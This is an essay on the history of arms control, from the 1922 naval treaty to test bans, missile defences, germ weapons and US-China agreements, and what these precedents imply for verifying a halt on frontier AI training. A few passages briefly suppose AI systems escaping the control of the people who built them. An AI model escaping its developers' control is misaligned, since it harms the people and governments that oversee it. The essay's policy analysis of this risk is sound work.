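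In December 1974, Kissinger told reporters he regretted not having thought harder, when the decisions were made, about "the implications of a MIRVed world". Krepon is sceptical, because Kissinger had warned Nixon in July 1970 about the danger to American missiles. Edmund Muskie, a senator at the time, also objected in the Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist* that the Senate had warned Kissinger and he had ignored it. Kissinger said in his defence that the Soviet Union was deploying 200 to 300 new missiles a year and America needed something to counter them. The Soviet deployments were a real problem, but Smith's freeze would have addressed them too.

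No one knows whether Moscow would have accepted the freeze, because American leaders, who had a lead and overestimated how long it would last, chose not to find out. The episode also shows how a government can use verification demands to avoid an agreement. If Washington demanded unlimited access to every Chinese laboratory, or Beijing insisted that America drop all its chip controls before talks began, it would be reasonable to ask whether the government making the demand wanted an agreement.

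### What carries over to AI

Stalin's regime was a serious obstacle in 1946 and probably in 1949. It is much harder to blame the Soviet system for America's continued work on the atomic bomb after November 1944 or for Nixon's refusal to offer a freeze. The record therefore supports a narrower claim than premise 3, namely that a ruler who badly wants a weapon and will not admit inspectors is a poor partner for a treaty that depends on inspections. Whether Xi is such a ruler depends on what he wants from AI and what he would let others see, and neither question is settled by his leading a one-party state.

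None of these races led to nuclear war, and the United States outlasted the Soviet Union, so a supporter of racing can argue that they turned out well. But the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and a single outcome is weak evidence of how likely a disaster was.

In one respect, falling behind might be more dangerous with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, extra warheads add little to its security, which is why York could argue that America would have been safe without a hydrogen bomb for a few years. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which making AI more capable would stop being useful. If they are right, a government has more reason to fear a rival's lead in AI than Truman had to fear a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

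The proposals of 1949 and 1969 also relied on tests that other countries could detect from far away. Training a model produces no fallout, and a company can test it without anyone outside noticing. The timing of Smith's plan is still relevant, because it would have limited a visible early step before the weapon was put inside missiles that nobody could inspect. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably to limit large collections of chips before companies train and copy the models that governments most fear.

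Truman and Nixon could also have stopped a weapons programme by giving an order. An American president who wanted to halt the training of frontier AI models would have to overrule private companies, and could not cite an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima to justify doing so.

But nuclear weapons did not threaten to escape from the people who built them. A hydrogen bomb in an American bunker endangered Moscow far more than Washington, so each government could believe that its own arsenal made it safer. Leaders who feared losing control of their own AI would have a reason to stop racing that Stalin did not have. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin seems to have feared neither the bomb's effects nor the arms race that followed.

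## Past races that were limited

Rival governments have sometimes accepted limits in the middle of an arms race, as they did for battleships in 1922, nuclear tests in 1963, missile defences in 1972 and blinding lasers in 1995. The Soviet Union or China joined three of these agreements, and none of the four depended on foreign inspectors. After each agreement, the rivals kept competing in ways it did not limit.

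### Battleships

The United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships at the end of the First World War. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed adding more than 50 large warships to the American fleet, enough to overtake Britain's. But America then fell into a recession, the war had drained Britain, and Japan lacked the resources to keep up. Somogyi and Blanton (2022) write in *The Washington Naval Treaty* that voters disliked arms spending and blamed earlier arms races for the war. Wilson's successor, Warren Harding, saw a political opportunity. In 1921 his Secretary of State invited the other naval powers to Washington and proposed stopping the race, even though the United States was the country best able to win it.

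The treaty they signed in February 1922, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped each navy's total tonnage of aircraft carriers and of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
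| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Most admirals thought capital ships would decide a war at sea. The five powers agreed that no new one could exceed 35,000 tons, and that they would not start building any for ten years from November 1921, apart from two for Britain and a few French and Italian replacements. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended this pause for the three largest navies to the end of 1936.

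The treaty also avoided the dispute over who should disarm first that later helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. The three leading navies had six months from the day the treaty took effect to make their surplus ships unfit for war, and 18 months to finish scrapping them. Japan wanted to keep its new battleship Mutsu. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a website for warship enthusiasts, Japan kept it in return for letting the Americans complete two ships that were over 90% built. Britain, which had no battleships under construction, could build two.

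The powers told one another the size and building dates of replacement ships but appointed no inspectors. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of agreements between the wars, found that they relied on good faith and on naval attachés, the embassy officers who reported on foreign fleets. It concluded that the signatories appear to have honoured the treaty. But Naval Gazing says navies widely cheated on tonnage, citing Japan's Mogami-class cruisers as an example. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if one separates the number of ships from their weight. An attaché could count battleships in a harbour but needed a ship's plans to know its exact weight. A secret battleship would have mattered far more than a somewhat overweight cruiser.

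The treaty also barred new fortifications on many Pacific islands. Japan kept foreign naval observers away from the islands it governed there, so American officers came to believe that it was fortifying them. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study found nothing in Japanese records to support this, but the suspicion led Americans to expect Japan to break other promises.

Cruisers were the main loophole in the Washington Naval Treaty. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not how many a navy could have, so a race to build them began. A conference in Geneva failed to stop it in 1927, and the powers did not agree on limits until 1930. The treaty also encouraged navies to build carriers, because their carrier allowances were mostly unused. Japan turned two unfinished capital ships into the carriers Akagi and Kaga, which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor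 in 1941.

The Washington Naval Treaty lapsed after Japan withdrew. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, and leaders who wanted an empire came to dominate its government. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and in January 1936 its delegates walked out of talks on a replacement. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders felt sure of winning any new race, and the Los Angeles Times cheered, "So now for a naval race!"

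The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study found that American voters had grown so attached to naval limits that the fleet was smaller than the treaty allowed. Washington was therefore poorly placed to threaten a naval buildup, and Japan had little to fear from ending the treaty. A country that pauses should stay able to resume. This is a point in favour of Irving's conditional pause, in which a company keeps its research staff.

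Premise 3 is that a rival might sign a treaty and then cheat. Japan may have cheated a little, but it did the most damage to the treaty by leaving openly after its leadership changed, and better inspections would not have prevented that.

### Nuclear tests

The campaign against nuclear tests grew out of fear of fallout, the radioactive dust that the tests spread. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of its crew died. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. They also cite a later American government study, which tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

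The three governments paused testing from 1958 to 1961 while they tried to negotiate a complete ban. They had trouble with underground tests because a small one looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. In 1958 experts from both sides meeting in Geneva concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the site of any suspicious tremor. American negotiators first asked for 20 visits a year and later for eight to ten, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five. The Soviet Union usually offered two or three, and at times none.

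The two sides were close on numbers, but Khrushchev hated the idea of inspectors. He wrote in his memoirs that "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". So although Soviet secrecy hid weakness, it was a real obstacle, as premise 4 supposes.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made them keener to reach an agreement. In June 1963 Kennedy pledged to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere if others did the same, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Negotiators then left underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil. They reached a deal after only 12 days in Moscow, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial (or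 Limited) Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Leaving out underground tests also won over people who wanted to keep testing. That April the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that the country could stay ahead in nuclear weapons only by testing "in all environments". They accepted the treaty on conditions that included further testing and better monitoring. Their support helped get it through the Senate, but underground tests became routine and the weapons kept improving.

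The US Air Force watched for violations of the test ban with a worldwide network of instruments. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes how the two governments handled leaks from underground tests. In January 1965 American instruments picked up debris outside Soviet borders from a Soviet explosion. In December 1970 an American test called Baneberry sent up a cloud 8,000 feet high, and radioactive particles drifted into Canada. Either leak could count as a breach, but the two governments complained in private and tacitly agreed not to publicise such incidents. The treaty survived because neither side thought the other was leaking on purpose. A treaty on AI would need similar tolerance for accidents, which could easily resemble cheating.

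The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty is still in force and has 125 parties, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but China is not one of them. Kennedy had hoped the treaty would isolate China, which was about to build a bomb, and he told his negotiator to sound out Moscow on joint action against the Chinese programme. China understood this, refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. The leading powers can usefully limit themselves even if the countries behind them don't join, but they should not expect those countries to respect a limit meant to hold them back.

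Underground tests are still in dispute. In 1996 the United States and China signed a ban on all nuclear tests, but neither has ratified it. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. American scientists are still working on how to detect underground tests, a problem negotiators set aside more than 60 years ago. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment meant to make "decoupled" tests easier to detect. A decoupled test takes place in a large underground cavity that muffles the tremor.

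### Missile defences

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, giving up most of a new technology that each might have used to protect its people. The treaty barred both countries from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, it first allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptor missiles apiece, and from 1974 only one site. If neither country could shoot down the other's missiles, neither would need to build more missiles to get past the other's defenses, and both would be afraid to strike first.

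The treaty also banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Laboratory research remained legal because neither government could observe what the other did indoors. Satellites could observe the large radars and interceptor sites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, which no earlier treaty had required. The Soviet Union built one large radar in a forbidden place, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and American satellites spotted it before it was working. In *National Security Decision Directive 313*, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, Washington told its delegates to press for the radar's removal. Moscow eventually admitted the breach and dismantled the radar.

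In the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union said that limits on missile defences would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". They got less than they hoped for, as both went on to put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals grew for years.

The treaty held for 30 years, until the United States left it. President George W. Bush announced the withdrawal in December 2001, saying the country needed defences against terrorists and small hostile states. As a candidate he had promised to offer Russia amendments first, but his administration never proposed any. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Within days, builders broke ground in Alaska on a site that the treaty would have banned, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

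The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted so long partly because missile defences did not work very well. The United States closed its one permitted site within months of activating it in October 1975, because it cost too much for the little protection it gave. A few interceptors were hopeless against thousands of Soviet warheads, but they looked more useful against a handful of North Korean ones, so the United States wanted missile defences again.

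### Blinding lasers

The closest precedent involving both the United States and China is the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. By the early 1990s, engineers could build a laser that could blind a person from more than a kilometre away and was light enough for one or two soldiers to carry. The US Army was developing one that fitted on a rifle. A Chinese state company was offering another, the ZM-87, at arms fairs, and advertised that it could injure eyes two to three kilometres away.

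Sweden, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned for a ban on blinding lasers. The United States at first opposed the ban, but in September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, and in October it cancelled a rifle-mounted laser weapon. On 13 October delegates in Vienna adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. China joined it in 1998, and the United States in 2009.

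The protocol succeeded partly because it required little. It does not ban researching, making or keeping blinding lasers, and it has no inspections. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle people, even if this occasionally blinds someone. Neither army needed to blind soldiers it could already shoot, and both had reason to fear that thousands of their own soldiers would come home blind.

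No army has openly fielded a laser designed to blind since such weapons were banned, but compliance is hard to judge because a laser that dazzles at long range can blind at short range. In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from China's base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen. China denied it. Even if the Pentagon was right, a laser designed only to dazzle would not have violated the ban.

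Relations between the two countries were poor in 1995. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan that summer and again the following March. But the United States now sees China as an equal, which it did not then, and would probably find the same concession harder to make.

### What the agreements had in common

The naval treaty, the test ban and the ABM Treaty all limited things visible from a distance. Blinding lasers are small and easy to hide, but the ban on them did not depend on visibility because cheating would have gained a country little. There were also few producers. Three navies mattered in 1922, three countries initially signed the test ban, and only two built large missile defences. Before each agreement, the rivals also shared a fear, whether of bankruptcy, fallout, nuclear war or blinded soldiers.

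Except for the naval treaty, these limits were easier to accept because they covered things of doubtful military value. Governments could go on testing weapons underground, missile defences were easy to overwhelm, and soldiers had better weapons than blinding lasers. Battleships, however, were central to naval strategy in 1922, so the Washington treaty is the best evidence that rivals can halt something they badly want. It was also the only one of the four limits to collapse within 20 years. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a limit on a highly valued weapon takes more work to maintain.

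Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has looked for cases of restraint well beyond treaties. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he notes that governments began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. Maas has listed about 160 possible cases of restraint in all, though many need further study.

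AI Impacts, a research group, uses a stricter definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for people who gave up a valuable technology because it would harm others. The naval powers would hardly qualify, since they were saving their own money. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) lists three finished case studies: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. None of these was mainly a contest between armies, so they are better evidence about resisting profit than about resisting pressure from a military rival. Still, a pause to avoid losing control of AI would demand less selflessness than the project's definition does, because losing control would also harm the people who built the system.

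### Giving up what nobody wanted

Governments may sign treaties giving up things they did not want anyway. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that arms treaties formally endorse political decisions governments have already made. In 1919, for example, Britain had told its armed forces to plan their budgets on the assumption that no major war would come for ten years. If he is right, successful treaties are weak evidence about whether rivals could give up something they both want.

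Maas warns that people underestimate how often governments have held back from building weapons, and how hard that was. They remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they dropped. When they do recall an abandoned weapon, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it had.

What governments were doing just before they signed helps test both views. America and Japan were still building battleships when the Washington conference met. The nuclear powers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The United States was building missile defences in 1972, and it was developing a blinding laser until the month delegates adopted a ban on such weapons. These were all active programmes that governments valued, but in each case they had an acceptable substitute, such as cruisers, underground tests, more missiles or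 lasers that only dazzle. Under Costlow's argument, treaties can still be useful in a stag hunt, where each government wants to stop, but only if the other does.

For frontier AI, the obvious substitute is to make better use of existing models. If Irving is right that these could drive economic growth for years, governments would give up much less by halting training than it first appears.

### How AI compares

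Whether AI resembles these cases depends on what a government would give up. The table compares autonomous weapons, frontier models and the use of AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

| | Autonomous weapons | Frontier models | AI control of nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders count it? | The vehicles, but not their software | Large data centres, but not algorithms | No |
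| Is its military value doubtful? | No | No | Yes |
| Do both sides fear it? | In part | Many scientists do, but leaders are divided | Yes |
| Are there few producers? | No | Fairly few | Yes, nine nuclear-armed states |

Autonomous weapons would be harder to limit than the weapons in these earlier races. A satellite can photograph a drone but not the software that determines whether it needs a pilot, and an army could change that software overnight. Drones are also cheap, many countries make them, and autonomy is valuable because it lets them keep operating when jamming cuts the link to a pilot. The ban on blinding lasers suggests a narrower approach of forbidding a purpose that disgusts soldiers as well as civilians and leaving the rest of the technology alone.

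Limiting AI control of nuclear launch would closely resemble limiting blinding lasers. Nobody could reliably inspect for such control, but a government would gain little by cheating and would risk a war it had not chosen. Other uses of AI are much harder to limit. AI attacks on a rival's power grid, for instance, are easy to hide and could be valuable in a war.

Frontier models are most like battleships, because both governments think they will be decisive, only a few producers can afford them, and the largest facilities are hard to hide. The naval treaty is therefore an encouraging precedent for a halt to the largest training runs. But companies that could not train bigger models would put their effort into algorithms and reinforcement learning instead, much as navies turned to cruisers and carriers under the treaty.

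Money is the biggest difference between AI and the past races that were limited. Maas observes that governments found it easier to give up technologies that had a long, uncertain path to success and earned nothing along the way, a feature he considers absent or weaker in AI. Battleships were very expensive every year, so treasury officials were glad to stop building them. Because frontier models earn money, economic officials in both the United States and China would be among the first to object to a halt.

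## Whether one-party states keep arms agreements

Between 1988 and 1991, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors watched. In the same years it ran a secret germ-weapons programme that violated a treaty it had helped to write. The germ-weapons programme is consistent with premise 3, that nobody can trust a one-party state to keep a bargain, but the destruction of the missiles is evidence against it.

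### Why the form of government might matter

People who expect democracies to keep their word better often point to audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on it. The political scientist James Fearon set out the idea in 1994 in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. In his model of a crisis, two leaders repeatedly choose whether to attack, back down or escalate. Backing down hurts a leader more the longer the public confrontation lasts, so one who keeps escalating is probably serious. By the same reasoning, if voters would throw out a president for breaking a treaty, other governments have some reason to trust him to keep it.

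Jessica Weeks, another political scientist, objects that dictators can lose their jobs too. She argues that party colleagues can punish a leader who doesn't personally control the security services and senior appointments, and that foreigners can see that he lacks this control. Khrushchev fell in 1964 because his colleagues had won over the secret police, which he did not control. Weeks tested her argument on military disputes from 1946 to 1999, assuming that a country resists a threat less often when it believes the threat. The target had about a 27% chance of responding with military action when a democracy or a single-party state made the threat, compared with 48% for personal dictatorships and 44% for new democracies.

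Chinese citizens also seem to care whether their government keeps its word. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) describes survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, who disapproved when their leaders made empty threats or commitments. But citizens can't vote their leaders out, and the colleagues who could restrain Xi have lost power. China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi has purged senior generals. If he now controls appointments and the police as Stalin did, Weeks's results for single-party states offer little reassurance, because the worry would be his personal power more than the party's.

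Even in democracies, audience costs may be small. Researchers who looked for them in crises since 1945 found hardly any, partly because voters cared more about the policy than about their leader's consistency. Voters might even approve of a president who broke an agreement with a country they disliked.

People also can't punish a leader for a breach they don't know about. This is the best argument for premise 3, because secrets are easier to keep in a country without a free press, independent courts or an opposition. Jacob Coxon could leave Anthropic and denounce it to millions of people, whereas a Chinese engineer who revealed a secret state project would probably go to prison. Beijing can therefore learn a good deal about American compliance from newspapers, while Washington would need inspectors or spies to learn as much about China's.

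A one-party state can impose a halt more quickly than a democracy can. In 2021 Beijing ordered Bitcoin miners to shut down. Like AI companies, they filled warehouses with specialised chips that used a great deal of electricity. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from 44% in May to almost nothing in July. By September it was back above a fifth, apparently because miners were operating in secret despite the ban. An American halt would probably take longer, since Congress would have to pass a law and the companies could challenge it in court, but it would be harder to reverse in secret.

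### The Soviet test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing in 1958 through parallel announcements, not a treaty. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would start again. Washington had learned of the announcement through intelligence channels, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, but only in time to draft a reply. The Soviet Union resumed testing two days after the announcement. In October it set off the largest bomb in history, with a force of about 50 million tons of TNT.

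Khrushchev said that his government had resumed nuclear tests "with an aching heart" because the West was threatening war over Germany (Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*). But an American official estimated that the Soviet Union had been arranging the logistics since the spring and had worked hard on new designs since 1958 (*Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*). The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not begin a large series of atmospheric tests until the following April.

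The Soviet Union did not cheat in the usual sense, since it broke no treaty and announced what it was doing. Burr and Montford point to pressure for new tests on both sides. During the pause, Los Alamos had also secretly carried out about 35 experiments, each with a small nuclear chain reaction that released less energy than a pound of TNT. The main harm to the United States was that it had not prepared to resume testing, while the Soviet Union had. A pause on AI would carry the same risk if one side's engineers designed the next model and assembled the chips while the other side's engineers moved to different jobs.

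In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped all nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, which amounted to a conditional pause. Ronald Reagan declined, and critics said that Moscow had just finished a series of tests. After eight months and two extensions, the Soviet government declared itself free to resume because American tests had continued, as the Associated Press reported in *Ends 8-Month Moratorium* (1986). After the Chernobyl accident, it extended the pause instead. It also let a private American group install seismometers near its main test site. The Soviet Union did not test again until February 1987, a year and a half after it stopped, although the United States kept testing throughout.

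### Germ weapons

The best evidence for Premise 3 comes from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans countries from developing, making or keeping germ weapons. Nixon had renounced such weapons unilaterally in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme. A new organisation, Biopreparat, posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines while it worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said it employed more than 30,000 people and the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000.

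In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible, and nobody could settle the question from outside. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson was able to show only after these disclosures that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

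A state had therefore broken a treaty on an enormous scale for nearly two decades. The United States suffered little military harm, since it could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. A secret AI project of that size might do it more harm.

But the convention had no inspectors and relied almost entirely on good faith, and each side suspected the other. Alibek said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found that they had stopped.

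The problem continued after one-party rule ended. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) concludes that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet biological weapons programme and still has one. Russia denies this. In the 1990s, when Russia held contested elections and had a fairly free press, its army still kept foreigners out of its main biological laboratories.

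### Missiles under inspection

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Each could send inspectors to the other's missile bases at short notice. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and monitored what left it around the clock, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

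Soviet compliance was good but not perfect. In 1990 American officials learned that Moscow had given missiles of a banned type to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without mentioning them in the negotiations. The larger breach came after inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia began testing a new cruise missile later that decade. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty, and it withdrew in 2019, nearly 28 years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

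The radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty falls somewhere between these two cases, because the Soviet Union lied about it but never got it working. Soviet officials claimed for six years that it was for tracking spacecraft before they admitted the breach.

### China and nuclear tests

China has signed fewer arms agreements than the Soviet Union did, so there is less evidence of whether it keeps them. It exploded 45 nuclear devices between 1964 and July 1996, then stopped and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never taken effect. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), says China has always kept to its moratorium on nuclear tests.

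On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with a force of hundreds of tons of TNT. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory of the nuclear test ban treaty. Ten months earlier, the State Department had reported only continuing "concerns". Beijing called the charge a pretext for America to resume its own tests. Trump had announced in October 2025 that America would do so.

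Outsiders have not been able to establish whether China held a nuclear test. The test-ban organisation's sensors picked up two tremors 12 seconds apart that day, but its network can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these were far smaller. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found a signal from the region of China's Lop Nur test site that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images from March and late June 2020 and found no significant change around the tunnels they examined. By mid-February 2026 no other government had confirmed the accusation, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

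DiNanno said that China had muffled its explosions in underground cavities. Liang cites an American scientific review that found this can make a blast in hard rock look 20 to 40 times weaker. A 300-ton explosion would then look like one of 8 to 15 tons, so a lack of clear evidence doesn't rule out Chinese tests. But American intelligence agencies have published too little for outsiders to check their case. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* made the same complaint about an earlier report during Trump's first term.

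Even if the accusation is true, the size of the tests matters. According to Liang, an experiment barely large enough to sustain a chain reaction would be useful mainly for safety and some simple designs, while explosions of several hundred tons could improve China's warheads. Rodgers and Bermudez also consider whether a safety experiment accidentally produced a nuclear explosion, as happened to the United States in the 1950s. Nobody alleges that China has resumed tests on the scale of those before 1996. The moratorium has therefore stopped tests large enough for other countries to detect easily, and the dispute is about smaller ones.

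### Poisons, germs and hackers

China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, declared that it once had chemical weapons plants, and lets in international inspectors. American reviewers could not determine whether China fully complies, because of its military research on drugs and toxins that could have peaceful uses (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*).

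The suspicions about biological weapons are more serious. The State Department believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, so if this is right, it broke the treaty for several years. China has filed a voluntary declaration every year since 1989 without mentioning the programme. The department says it doesn't have enough information to tell whether China destroyed what it made, and no inspector has the right to check.

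The agreement most similar to one on AI was about hacking. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Ordinary espionage was still allowed. The security company FireEye studied 262 intrusions by 72 groups it believed were based in China, and reported in 2016 that the number of intrusions had fallen by about 90% in two years.

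That drop began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi made his promise, so the promise cannot have caused all of it. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking that May, and Xi was bringing the army's hackers under tighter control. The intrusions also did not stop entirely. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts against seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the agreement. Some hackers may also have become better at hiding. By late 2018, with a trade war under way, American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the deal.

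Still, when Washington could identify the hackers and was threatening sanctions, Chinese conduct seems to have changed for a time. The agreement had no inspectors, but the victims' computers held evidence. A secret training run in a Chinese data centre would leave no such evidence in America.

### Building without breaking a treaty

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 nuclear warheads, with more in production, compared with more than 300 in 2020. No treaty caps the number, so China has broken no promise, but the build-up makes its claim that it "does not engage in a nuclear arms race" hard to believe.

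The difficulty is getting China to sign at all. Beijing says it will not join three-way talks until America and Russia, which have several thousand warheads each, make deep cuts. In April 2026 its disarmament chief went further and said China had "no interest" in American-proposed talks on strategic stability, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*. He saw the talks as an attempt to shift the burden of disarmament onto others. China has usually resisted limits that would freeze it in an inferior position. This resistance matters for AI because a halt would preserve the American lead, but it is more an objection to the terms than evidence that China would cheat on a deal it liked.

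Beijing has been more flexible in private. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were quietly holding talks about China's arsenal and suspected nuclear tests (Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). The next month, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that China had proposed visits to each country's nuclear facilities. The discussions were informal and had produced no agreement.

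### What democracies do

Democracies have cheated on arms treaties too. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have tanks, military aircraft or poison gas after the First World War. During the Weimar Republic, the German army secretly worked on all three at bases in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed the cooperation, and a former chancellor denounced it in parliament. The government fell the next day, which is close to a textbook case of audience costs, but the army kept its bases until 1933.

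The United States more often leaves agreements openly. Since 2001 it has announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another. In 2018 it also abandoned the deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Washington had reasons each time, including Russian violations of the INF Treaty, but Iran lost the benefits of its deal even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that it was complying.

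The State Department says that the United States complied with all its arms control obligations in 2024. A country can do so and still leave treaties, since most allow withdrawal after notice. A secret breach does more harm than an open withdrawal because the other side doesn't know to respond. The length of the notice would matter a great deal for AI, because six months, which is ample warning for a naval treaty, is almost the whole estimated lead of American laboratories over Chinese ones.

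American promises can also fail before they take effect, because a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Presidents can avoid a Senate vote by making less formal agreements, but their successors can drop those at once. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A year later, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired. Trump's administration refused to keep observing its limits, partly because they did not cover China (The Washington Times, 2026).

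Chinese leaders may therefore expect an American commitment to last about four years. China's foreign ministry complains of a "certain country" that has withdrawn from treaties and become the biggest source of instability. The complaint is self-serving, but a Chinese planner deciding whether to close a data centre would have to consider who might win the next American election. Xi faces no such election, though he is in his seventies and nobody knows who will succeed him.

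### What the statistics say

Great powers have made too few arms agreements for a reliable statistical comparison, so researchers have mostly studied other promises. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds studied military alliances tested by war between 1816 and 1944 and found that democracies were less likely to break their promises. A year later, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, arguing that the turnover of leaders and coalitions makes democratic policy less steady.

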